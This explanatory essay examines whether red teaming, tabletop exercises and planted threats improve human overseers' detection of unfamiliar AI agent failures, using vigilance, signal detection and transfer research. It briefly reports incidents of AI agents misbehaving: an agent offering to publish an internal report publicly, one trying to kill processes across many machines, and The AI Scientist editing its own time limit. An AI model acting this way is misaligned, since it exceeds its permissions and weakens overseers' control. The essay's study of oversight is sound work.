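# Do red teaming and tabletop exercises train people to notice new AI failures?

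## What is claimed, and what would count as transferable vigilance?

An AI overseer is a person whose job includes checking what an AI system does and stepping in when it fails. Organisations increasingly use artificial failures to prepare overseers. In red teaming, people look for a system's weaknesses by deliberately trying to make it fail. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator guides a group through an invented incident, and the participants say how they would handle it. Both practices can be useful even if they train no one, because red teaming finds faults for developers to repair and a tabletop exercise can expose a gap in an emergency plan. It is harder to establish whether they also make participants better at noticing real failures, especially kinds that nobody put into the exercise.

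A software developer who works with a coding agent is one such overseer. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a goal in plain language and pursues it by running commands and editing files. For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve each command and edit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

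Suppose the developer has spent an afternoon red teaming the agent, getting it to issue commands that would delete files or wipe a database, and has learned to spot them. Some weeks later, the agent tries to upload a report to an internal drive. The upload fails, and the agent proposes to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Nothing gets deleted, and approving uploads to such a site is usually routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists this attempt to publish a report among real incidents inside the company, where an automated checker blocked it. The developer might catch the leak if the practice had built a habit of asking what each command would do, but might also approve the upload after checking only for deletions.

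Without special training, people do badly at this job. In the experiment Anthropic reports, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic, which was making the case for its own product, has since made that checker the default for most individual and team users. The agent still asks its user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

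### Laws and policies that count on a human checker

Much of AI governance assumes that a person like this developer will notice when something goes wrong. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that agent builders and policymakers both treat the user as the safety mechanism. They cite OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, in which the company told users "you're always in control" because the system would request permission before consequential actions. They respond that a pause button doesn't help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They add that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because its user grows complacent. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further and argue that long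 use of AI systems erodes the abilities needed for oversight.

The European Union's AI Act contains an unusually explicit statement of what an overseer should be able to do. Article 14 of the Act covers systems that the law classes as high-risk. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables overseers to do five things:

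- understand its capacities and limits and monitor it, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

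For remote biometric identification, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. The article does not set a detection rate for overseers to reach or require any exercises.

As of December 2026, these duties are law but do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an EU amending law of July 2026, set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk because of the product-safety laws in Annex I. It also softened a duty that already applies. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI were sufficiently literate in it, but now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy.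 Companies therefore have some time, and a good deal of freedom, to decide how to prepare their overseers.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, recommends structured practice for people whose work AI has taken over, much as pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. This practice keeps up people's knowledge of the work by having them do it themselves. Red teaming and tabletop exercises instead give people experience of failure, so evidence that one kind of practice works does not necessarily show that the other does.

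### Watching for something that rarely happens

Vigilance is the readiness to notice rare failures during long stretches of normal operation. Its scientific study began with British airborne radar observers in the Second World War, who searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines on flights that lasted many hours. They had extensive training and every reason to care, but the chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that they missed more and more of the submarines' radar blips as their watch went on.

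The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he rebuilt the task in a laboratory. Observers watched a thin line move in regular steps around a plain white background, like the hand of a clock, and had to report its rare double steps (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Their accuracy dropped by about 10 percent in the first half hour of a two-hour watch, then declined more slowly. Later experiments have reproduced this "vigilance decrement" many times.

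*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth also tested remedies. A telephone call in the middle of the task, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or abolish the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. An exercise that leaves overseers with little more than a resolution to be careful seems similar to urging them to be attentive, and may be just as ineffective.

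Some kinds of practice protect against the decline. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which people practised a detection task for several hundred trials, until it became automatic. Their performance then held steady through the session, while performance on tasks that still needed deliberate effort dropped as usual. Hundreds of trials with the same sort of target can make it easy for an overseer to spot, but nobody has had that practice with a new kind of failure.

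People who check machines face two further difficulties. The first is the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when they are rare. Failures are usually much more common in exercises than in ordinary work, so exercises don't reproduce the rarity that makes failures easy to miss. The second difficulty comes from automated aids. An overseer who misses a problem because the aid raised no alarm makes an omission error, and one who follows the aid's wrong advice makes a commission error. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found both errors among experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent the underlying bias. That conclusion predates today's AI systems and exercises, but anyone who expects practice to help still needs to show that it does.

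### Awareness, detection and response

The statement that exercises "prepare people for AI failures" can mean at least three things, and different evidence bears on each.

The claim that these exercises train people to notice new AI failures can mean that practice raises awareness. After an exercise, participants know that agents leak data or that fluent answers can be false, and they take the possibility of such failures more seriously. A questionnaire can establish this.

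The claim can mean that practice makes participants better at picking out failures in a real stream of AI output, compared with their own earlier performance or with similar people who had no practice. Only a test that mixes failures with normal cases can establish this.

The claim can also mean that practice improves how the organisation responds once somebody has raised the alarm. People know whom to call, who may shut the system down and what to tell customers. The evidence would be faster and better decisions after the alarm.

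Article 14 makes much the same distinctions, listing remaining aware of automation bias, detecting anomalies and halting the system as separate abilities. In practice, too, people can have one without the others. The radar observers knew that submarines were out there, so they did not lack awareness. A company may have an excellent shutdown procedure that nobody starts because nobody saw anything wrong. A tabletop exercise that opens by announcing an incident does not require participants to notice it themselves.

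Transferable vigilance here means an improved ability to detect failures, including ones the person has not practised. Better awareness and better response are also valuable, and either may be reason enough to run an exercise. But an organisation that relies on a human checker to find faults depends on that person's ability to detect them.

### Telling skill from suspicion

When an overseer judges each action of an AI system, stopping a real failure is a hit and letting one through is a miss. Stopping a normal action is a false alarm, and letting one through is a correct pass. The hit rate is the share of failures the overseer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal actions the overseer stops.

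A higher hit rate alone does not prove that people have become more skilful, since someone who stops every action will catch every failure. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have applied to vigilance since the early 1960s, separates skill from readiness to raise the alarm. In its simplest form, every action gives the overseer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. The amounts follow a bell curve for normal actions and another of the same width, but with a higher average, for failures. The overseer raises the alarm whenever the evidence passes a certain threshold.

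That threshold is the criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before raising an alarm. Lowering it yields more catches and more false alarms. The distance between the two averages, in units of the curves' standard deviation, is the sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime". It expresses how well a person tells failures from normal cases, whatever their readiness to raise an alarm. The formula is

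d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.50) is 0. Only 5% lies below −1.64, so z(0.05) is −1.64.

Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 AI actions, 10 of which are failures. The reviewer catches half of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 normal actions, which gives 5 catches and about 50 false alarms. The reviewer's d' is 0 − (−1.64), or about 1.64. After some training, the reviewer catches 7 of the 10 failures. Two different changes could explain the improvement.

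| | Failures caught, of 10 | Normal actions flagged, of 990 | Alarms that are real | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 (50%) | about 50 (5%) | 9% | 1.64 |
| Training adds only suspicion | 7 (70%) | about 130 (13%) | 5% | 1.64 |
| Training adds skill | 7 (70%) | about 50 (5%) | 12% | 2.17 |

If training has only made the reviewer more suspicious, the curves stay where they were and the threshold drops from 1.64 to about 1.12. The reviewer then catches two more failures but also stops about 80 more normal actions. If training has added skill, the threshold stays at 1.64 and failures stand out more clearly from normal actions, so the reviewer catches two more failures with no additional false alarms.

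Suspicion can still be useful. On these figures, it adds about 40 false alarms for each extra failure caught, which is worthwhile if a missed failure means a lost database and a false alarm means a half-minute delay. But an employer could get the same result without any exercise by telling reviewers to stop anything doubtful. The suspicion may also fade, because people who stop 130 harmless actions for every 7 real failures have good reason to relax again.

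Practice can also increase correct detections while reducing false ones. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1961 symposium at which a participant reported that observers improved in both ways from one day to the next. The participant supposed that, under signal detection theory, this meant the observers had adopted a stricter criterion. Donald Broadbent, one of the psychologists who brought the theory into vigilance research, disagreed. He explained that a stricter criterion reduces both correct and false detections, and that correct detections can rise while false ones fall only if the gap between the signal and noise distributions widens.

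Anthropic reported how often the 1,053 testers in its experiment refused the dangerous command, but not how often they refused harmless ones (the false-alarm rate), so nobody can calculate their sensitivity (d'). A rough substitute is the rate at which people reject permission prompts in ordinary use, about 3%. If the testers also refused 3% of harmless commands, their d' was only about 0.8. Refusals of the dangerous command fell from 17% to 5% over a session, which could have more than one cause. If the false-alarm rate fell from roughly 4% to under 1%, a growing reluctance to refuse anything would explain the whole drop, with no loss of sensitivity. If the false-alarm rate stayed steady, the testers became worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones.

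They may also have stopped reading the prompts. Klein and Feltmate point out that someone who looks away for a while produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. They also warn that when false alarms are already close to zero, a change of criterion alone can look like a loss of sensitivity, because the false-alarm rate can hardly fall further. Both cautions apply to people who approve 97% of what they see. They also matter for training, because someone who no longer reads the prompts gains nothing from knowing more kinds of failure.

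### How far the improvement reaches

Sensitivity belongs to a person and a kind of failure together. The developer from the beginning may have a high d' for destructive commands and a low one for leaks. So besides asking whether training raised sensitivity, one has to ask for which failures. It helps to distinguish four degrees of transfer, each more demanding than the one before:

1. The same failure again. The developer practised on a command that wipes a certain database, and the agent issues that command in earnest.
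2. A new instance of a practised kind. The agent tries to kill processes across some two thousand machines' worth of running jobs, as Claude once did inside Anthropic. The developer has never seen the command, but it is destructive in a familiar way.
3. A new kind of failure in the same system. The agent deletes nothing and offers to publish an internal report.
4. A new kind of failure in real work with another system. The developer moves to a research team that uses an agent to run experiments. Passi and Singh describe such a case from tests of The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to edit the code and extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

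Psychologists call it near transfer when practice improves performance on similar tasks, and far transfer when it improves performance on tasks that share little with the practised one. Noticing a new instance of a practised kind of failure requires near transfer. Noticing a new kind of failure in another system requires something close to far transfer, which researchers have found much harder to produce. A new kind of failure in the same system falls between the two, depending on what it has in common with the practised one. For example, learning to look out for delete commands would not help a developer with the leaked report, but learning to ask "who could see this afterwards, and can I undo it?" would help quite a lot.

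The usual test for the more demanding degrees of transfer is a held-out failure, a kind of failure excluded from training. Anthropic's checker had a similar test, in which the safety firm Apollo Research gave the company one set of successful attacks to learn from and withheld another. On the withheld attacks, the improved checker caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The human testers were not trained or tested in a comparable way.

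Testing people on a held-out failure is not enough by itself, because suspicion transfers very easily. An overseer who leaves an exercise inclined to stop more of everything will stop more failures of every kind, including held-out ones, and a count of catches alone cannot distinguish this from far transfer. Evidence for transferable vigilance must therefore show more hits on unpractised failures without a matching rise in false alarms. The test must also include a fair number of failures. A reviewer whose true hit rate is 50% will catch seven or more out of ten about one time in six by luck, so the improvement in the worked example would prove very little about a single person.

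### Why confidence and simulator scores are weaker evidence

Organisers commonly ask participants after an exercise whether they feel better prepared. The answers are informative about awareness and morale, but they are poor evidence of detection because people are unaware of the failures they miss. A developer who approves a leak sees the task finish normally and may never learn of the mistake, so nothing corrects an inflated opinion of the training. Confidence could even do harm if people who feel prepared check less closely.

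A quasi-transfer test, which tests training in a simulator instead of in real work, is considerably better because it records what people do. Unlike in real work, the organisers also know how many failures there were, so they can count the misses. But participants generally know they are being tested and may expect something to go wrong. Sessions are short, failures are frequent, and nobody has a deadline of their own that makes interruptions costly. These conditions help keep people vigilant, whether or not they have been trained. Anthropic's experiment shared some of these features, although its purpose was hidden and each session had just one planted dangerous command. A good score in a simulator shows that a person can detect a new kind of failure when primed to look for one, but not whether they would do so during ordinary work, after hundreds of harmless approvals. Poor results are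 more informative, because training that brings no improvement even under these favourable conditions is unlikely to bring one at work.

Tests in real work have the opposite weakness, because failures are rare and nobody has a full list of those that were missed. A partial solution is a planted threat, which is an artificial threat inserted into real or simulated work to train or test the people checking it. Whoever planted the threat knows it was there, and the people checking don't know when it will come.

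## Does training carry over to unlike tasks?

Schools used to defend much of their drill by saying that it improved pupils' attention and accuracy in general. At the start of the twentieth century, the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested that belief. In one of their experiments, subjects practised spotting things, which is similar to what an overseer has to do.

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had five people practise marking every word that contained both an e and an s. Before and after, they also looked for words with other pairs of letters, for misspelled words, and for the letter A among 500 random capitals. They became considerably better at the practised search, but neither the gain in speed nor the gain in accuracy carried over fully to the other searches. Among the other searches, accuracy improved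 most for words with s and p and for words with e and r, on pages laid out like the practice pages. Each of those pairs shares a letter with the practised one.

This pattern fits the theory of identical elements, according to which practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements. An element can be a letter to look for, a column width or a habit of moving the eyes. Under this theory, people have no general power of observation that grows with use.

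People's sensitivity could improve on the task they practised. One subject who practised marking prepositions went from 16 wrong marks to 2 and from 10 omissions to 4, while working faster. Results on unpractised tasks were erratic. One subject practised on verbs for 90 minutes, and errors in marking other parts of speech fell from 15 to 4. Another practised on verbs for about 250 minutes, and errors on the other parts of speech rose from 15 to 50.

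Thorndike and Woodworth warned against taking individual records too seriously, but concluded that speed was more likely to improve than accuracy. Some of the gain in speed came from simply taking a test twice, since eight people who had no practice between the tests also got faster. Their total omissions rose too, from 58 to 78. Still, overseers may finish an exercise reading permission prompts faster but missing more of the failures the exercise didn't cover.

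### Having the knowledge and not thinking of it

Transfer can also fail between problems that have a lot in common, because people don't notice the similarity. The standard demonstration uses a puzzle in which a doctor has a ray that can destroy a stomach tumour, but at the necessary strength it also destroys the healthy tissue in its path. At lower strengths it harms neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they reach the necessary strength only where they meet.

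Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave people a military story with the same solution as the medical puzzle. A general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on the roads will go off under any large force, so he splits his army into small groups that converge along different roads. In one experiment, 27 students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a memory test, and then tried the medical puzzle. The experimenters told 12 of them that one of the stories might give a hint, without saying which, and 11 of the 12 solved it. Of the 15 who were told nothing about a hint, three solved it, two of them only partially. In earlier experiments, fewer than 10% of people who had read no story found the solution.

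The two groups remembered the general's story equally well. Twelve of the 15 people without a hint said it had not occurred to them to use the stories. So they had the knowledge, and would very probably have used it if someone had suggested it.

The groups were small, but later studies have found similar results. Pedone (2001) reports that in this line of research, typically about 10% of people solve the puzzle with no story, about 30% solve it after reading one, and roughly another 50% solve it once they get the hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that people who read the story but got no hint did no better than people who had read no story.

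An overseer at work is in the same position as the 15, whereas people tested at the end of a workshop are like the 12, because they assume the workshop is relevant to the test. High scores on such a test therefore have the same weakness as simulator scores.

A helpful example can also narrow people's thinking. In another of the 1980 experiments, 28% of people without a story proposed protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays. Only 2% of those who had the general's story and instructions to use it did. This narrowing does no harm when the example fits, but an overseer who has rehearsed one memorable incident may look for that incident and consider fewer alternatives.

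Comparing cases that share a principle is a partial remedy. According to Needham and Begg (1991), people who had read a single story rarely applied it unprompted, even when the experimenter stated its principle or drew a diagram of it. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tested whether concrete cases help people form a general schema. People who read two stories with the same principle, and were asked to describe how the stories were alike, reliably applied the principle unprompted. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that the better these descriptions captured the shared solution, the more likely people were to solve the puzzle, with or without a hint. In their own experiments, three stories helped more than one only if people made specific comparisons between them.

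For an AI exercise, this favours giving participants two incidents that look different but share a cause, then asking what the incidents have in common. A facilitator who presents one incident and states the lesson at the end is using the method that worked badly. Varied practice in flight simulators rests on an idea similar to using two incidents.

Even the two-story effect is fragile. Needham and Begg cite a study by Spencer and Weisberg in which the unprompted transfer disappeared when a new experimenter presented the puzzle, printed in a different ink and typeface from the stories.

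### Distance has more than one dimension

Spencer and Weisberg changed the surroundings but kept the problem the same, which makes their test hard to place on a single scale from "near" to "far" transfer. Barnett and Ceci addressed this difficulty in 2002 by proposing a taxonomy with several dimensions, so that the same test can be near on one and far on another. Tasks can differ in their content, their purpose, where people do them, how much time has passed since the training, whether people work alone or with others, and whether the task is, for example, written or spoken.

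A developer who spent an afternoon getting a coding agent to issue destructive commands might encounter a new one three months later, at their own desk, while trying to finish a release before the weekend. Noticing it would be near transfer in content, but fairly far in time and very far in purpose. During the exercise, the developer's whole purpose was to find failures. Now the developer is trying to ship the software, and a failure interrupts that work.

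The term "far transfer" in research summaries is easy to misread. It usually means that the test task differs in content from the training task. Most experiments test people soon after training and in much the same setting, so a good result doesn't show whether the training would help much later or in a different setting.

### Training the mind in general

People often fail to carry particular knowledge from one task to another, but training might still improve the faculties that every task uses. Cognitive training aims to do this by having people practise demanding mental exercises that draw on abilities such as memory, reasoning and attention. In many studies, people train working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In others, they learn chess, music or video games.

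*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis covering 332 samples and 21,968 participants. An ordinary meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. A second-order meta-analysis averages the results of several meta-analyses and estimates how much they differ for reasons other than chance.

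The measure of success was Hedges' g, which here means how many standard deviations more the trained group improved than the control group. With a g of 0.30, the average trained person ends up at about the 62nd percentile of the control group.

Placebo effects and publication bias can inflate such a figure. People who know they are in training expect to improve and may try harder on the final test. To allow for this placebo effect, Sala and colleagues looked separately at studies with an active control group, whose members did another engaging, mentally demanding activity. Publication bias arises when researchers publish mainly encouraging results. Because small studies give erratic results, the published small studies will then show larger effects than the large ones. One correction fits a line relating each study's effect to its imprecision, then uses the line to estimate the effect a perfectly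 precise study would find.

| Practice and test | Samples in the raw estimate | Raw effect (g) | With active controls and bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory practice, tested on other memory tasks (near transfer) | 99 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Working memory practice, tested on abilities such as reasoning, speed and language (far transfer) | 119 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| The same far-transfer studies plus video games, music, chess and exergames, which combine physical exercise with mental games | 233 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

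After the corrections, an effect remains for near transfer but not for far transfer. The corrected estimate for near transfer was 0.49 for typically developing children and 0.14 for adults, the people employers train as overseers. Sala and colleagues doubt that even near transfer reflects better memory. They think people more likely learn strategies that suit a certain type of memory test.

Much of the measured far transfer depends on the choice of control group. An earlier paper, *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017), reported that music lessons for children had a far-transfer effect of 0.25 standard deviations compared with children who had done nothing special, and 0.03 compared with children who had done another activity. The near-transfer effect of working memory training was about the same in both comparisons, at 0.46 and 0.44. An organisation that compares people who did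 an exercise with people who did their usual work is making the first kind of comparison, which makes far transfer look larger.

### The dispute over cognitive training

Gobet and Sala (2023), in *Cognitive Training*, argue that the question is settled and that money for research on far transfer should go elsewhere. They mainly criticise the habit of explaining every difference between studies. They borrow an example from the methodologists Schmidt and Hunter, in which a computer generated 30 studies of the link between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. All 30 came from a single true correlation of 0.33, and the organisations' sizes were assigned at random. Yet the studies' correlations ran from −0.10 to 0.56, and the link seemed to hold more often in large organisations than in small ones. Cognitive training studies are just as prone to such false patterns, because the median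 group has about 20 people, while a study would need around 175 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30.

Forty-eight researchers in the field, led by Green, argued in 2019 that training programmes differ, that each should have its own pattern of effects, and that inconsistent methods make the studies hard to compare. Gobet and Sala answer that one can test whether the programmes differ. In their data, far transfer varied no more between programmes than chance would produce.

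Defenders of far transfer have some good replies. In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2021) reanalysed a later meta-analysis of music training by Sala and Gobet, using the original data and code. They found that some of the active control groups had practised something very close to the final test. For example, children in one control group trained on the sounds of words and were then tested on them. If music pupils do as well as these children, music may still have helped them. When Bigand and Tillmann removed the 21 most lopsided comparisons, they found a significant effect of 0.234. They are right that an active control group does not guarantee a fair comparison, but the effect is still small, and it concerns children's school and mental abilities.

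The strongest counterevidence comes from a classroom experiment in Mainz, Germany. Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, randomly assigned 31 first-grade classes, with 572 children, to working memory training or ordinary lessons. The training lasted about half an hour a day for 25 school days, and teachers introduced it as normal schoolwork, so the children did not know they were in an experiment. Shortly after the training ended, the trained children were better at working memory tasks but no better at anything else tested. After 12 to 13 months, they were ahead in geometry, abstract reasoning and holding back impulsive responses, by 0.24 to 0.38 standard deviations. Three years after the training, they were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school, though this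 figure covers only the 393 children whose parents reported their school track.

These results conflict less with the meta-analysis than they seem to. Sala and colleagues included only effects measured immediately after training, because so few studies had followed people for longer. At that point, Berger and colleagues found no far transfer either. They argue that a better working memory helps a child learn more from each later lesson, so the benefit accumulates. This is plausible for six-year-olds with years of school ahead of them, but there is less reason to expect it from adults after a half-day workshop. This is also only one experiment and, however well designed, it needs repeating.

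NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) reported a 20-year follow-up of people aged 65 and over who had tried one of three kinds of training. Only training in detecting objects rapidly was associated with a lower rate of dementia diagnoses, by 25%. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026) adds that the people who benefited had also had follow-up sessions one to three years later. If the training caused this, its effects carried over to an outcome very unlike the trained task, but a dementia diagnosis doesn't measure how well someone notices things.

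The evidence on driving comes closer. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels*, a 2025 trial report, cites a study in which the same speed training reduced at-fault car collisions by 48%. If that result holds up, practice at a screen helped people avoid real accidents. The theory of identical elements would predict this, since both the training and driving through a busy junction require people to pick out objects quickly while dividing their attention.

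### Knowledge of AI failures is a different thing to train

AI exercises may still work despite these results. The cognitive training programmes tried to enlarge general capacities, while a red-teaming session mostly teaches people about a domain, for instance that agents look for ways around an obstacle or that a harmless-looking upload can expose a private file. People can benefit from knowing these things without a larger working memory. Sala and Gobet recommend that professional training concentrate on the subject matter of the profession. Experiments that teach people a model's failure patterns test this kind of knowledge, so the failure of brain training is weak evidence of how they will turn out.

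Organisers sometimes make the broader claim that their exercises turn participants into more vigilant people. The null results are relevant to this claim because it is about a general capacity, like the claims made for chess and music.

Training can teach people an abstract rule that applies to many cases, which is broader than knowledge of particular failures but narrower than a general improvement in thinking. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking About Everyday Problems* (1986), Fong, Krantz and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, which says that a large sample is a more reliable guide than a small one. Some participants learned the rule in the abstract, some worked through examples, and some did both. All three groups then reasoned better about everyday problems than people without training, and the group that did both improved most. When the examples all came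 from one type of problem, people improved about as much on other types as on the type they had studied.

In the most telling part of the work, the researchers telephoned students from an introductory statistics course at home, some at the start of term and others at the end, supposedly for a survey of opinions about sport. One question was why the best new baseball player of the year usually does less well in his second season. Students called at the end of the course were more likely to recognize that an outstanding first season is usually partly luck. They applied their training to a new subject, in a new place and for a new purpose, without any hint that the call was about statistics.

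The students used their rule when the readers of the general's story did not use theirs because the students had practised on many problems over a whole term, whereas the readers had met a single example. The course also refined an idea that the students already used, since people have a rough grasp of the law of large numbers before they are taught it. Both conditions seem achievable in an AI exercise. Most people already ask "Who could see this afterwards, and can I undo it?" in other parts of their lives, and a trainer could have them apply that question to dozens of unlike actions by an agent.

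One large difference remains between the students and an overseer. The caller asked the students to explain something, so they had to recognise which rule fitted but did not have to notice that there was anything to explain. An overseer on the sixtieth permission prompt of the day gets no such question. The statistics course is therefore good evidence that people can apply a rule to new problems, but weaker evidence that they will do so when nobody has pointed the problem out.

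### Can people train alertness itself?

Practice might help with noticing more directly, by training people to sustain their attention. Feedback is the obvious method, since it reduced the decline in performance during Mackworth's watch-keeping experiments. In *Training for Vigilance on the Move* (2018), James Szalma, Peter Hancock and colleagues used it with students and soldiers who had to detect targets while moving through a video game. Some participants received feedback on their performance during a training phase. When the researchers withdrew it, these participants still did better than those who had never had it.

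So the benefit of feedback can last after the feedback stops, which is encouraging because overseers rarely learn of their misses in real work. But participants played the same game in both phases. They may have become more alert, or they may have learned what the targets looked like and when to expect them, and the second explanation is enough to explain the result.

Research on commercial video games gives some reason to doubt that training carries over to unlike tasks. Sala and Gobet describe an experiment that trained people on four action games with different demands. The players improved only in the abilities that their own game exercised, although enthusiasts have claimed that fast action games improve visual attention in general. In the 2019 meta-analysis, the far-transfer effect of action games on adults was 0.08 before correction and −0.01 after it. There is also a commercial exercise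 for alertness, called Freeze Frame. The 2025 trial report describes it as a way to engage alertness, but the trial measured changes in a brain-scan marker of the chemical acetylcholine, which would not show an employer whether people catch more failures.

The experiments here support the idea that task knowledge transfers, but they don't prove that alertness does. To separate the two, an experimenter has to test people on a task where their task knowledge doesn't help. For example, people could be trained with feedback to watch for rare marks on a screen, then tested without feedback on rare changes in a sound. Knowing what the marks looked like wouldn't help them detect the changes in sound, so higher sensitivity to those changes would point to better sustained attention.

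## Do planted threats train people to catch real ones?

Airport security screeners and office workers get more practice with planted threats than almost anyone else. Screeners search X-ray images of baggage for weapons and bombs, and at many airports the X-ray system occasionally adds the image of a weapon that isn't in the bag. Office workers receive fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals send to steal passwords or install harmful software, and their employers record who clicks the link. Like AI overseers, both groups have to pick out rare threats among many harmless cases. Researchers have studied both kinds of practice with large numbers of working people, and X-ray training looks far more successful than phishing drills.

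### Why people miss rare threats

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people a mock baggage-screening task and varied how often a target appeared. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Experience does not remove this "prevalence effect". *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites experiments that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

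One leading explanation is that when targets become rare, people want more evidence before they call something a threat, and they give up searching sooner. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that most of the change is in the criterion for calling something a threat, not in sensitivity (d'). People catch fewer targets, but they also raise fewer false alarms. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that in eye-tracking studies, people look at fewer of the objects in each image as targets become rarer.

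So a screener who misses a rare gun has not necessarily forgotten what guns look like, and a lesson about guns may not help. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven other remedies, such as having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people detect more of the rare targets. For that one, Wolfe's team put short spells of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, between long spells of rare targets without feedback, but false alarms also went up.

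Caruso and colleagues attribute this result to people learning from the feedback that targets are common and still expecting them after the feedback stops. A later experiment found the same with newly trained airport screeners, who searched five sets of bags in which threats were rare except in the fourth set. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners detected more threats in the fourth set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth. Such bursts of frequent threats mainly make people more suspicious, without making them better at telling threats from harmless items.

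Feedback can also push people the other way. When targets are rare and people are told after every image whether they were right, they mostly hear that they were right to find nothing. This seems to make them more reluctant to raise an alarm. Caruso and colleagues cite studies of road hazards and of diseased blood cells in which the prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback. A developer who approves one harmless command after another gets similar feedback each time the work carries on. In other experiments, researchers falsely told people that they had missed targets, and those people then caught more of them. A false report probably can't teach anyone what a target looks like, so this too is evidence that feedback can change how many targets people catch without making them more skilled.

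Planted threats also have to be of particular types, which limits how much a burst of them can help people notice new types. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for prohibited items in X-rayed bags. Players were very bad at detecting the types of item that almost never appeared, even though they saw other prohibited items frequently. The rarity of each type seems to matter, not just the rarity of threats overall. If so, an overseer who sees many planted deletions may still miss a leak, because leaks remain as rare as before.

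### How airports plant threats

Many airports use threat image projection to make threats less rare. It works as follows:

1. The machine X-rays a passenger's bag. For a small share of bags, usually between 1% and 4%, the system takes a prerecorded image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item from a library and projects it onto a random place in the image of the bag.
2. The screener inspects the image as usual, without knowing that anything in it is fictional.
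3. If the screener suspects a threat, he or she presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had projected one.
4. If it had, the screener inspects the same bag again without the projection. If it had not, colleagues search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.
5. If the screener lets a projected threat through, the system reports the miss.

The system gives screeners something to find and alerts them to misses, which they would otherwise rarely learn about. It also keeps a score for each screener. European Union rules require extra training for those who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

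*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million projections to 728 screeners at a European airport. Over four years, the average share of projections that screeners caught rose to around 90%. The rise may have come from experience and training, better recruitment, or screeners' growing familiarity with the images, and the data cannot separate these explanations. Each of the airport's two libraries held about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the projected images a year, so many could stay in use for years.

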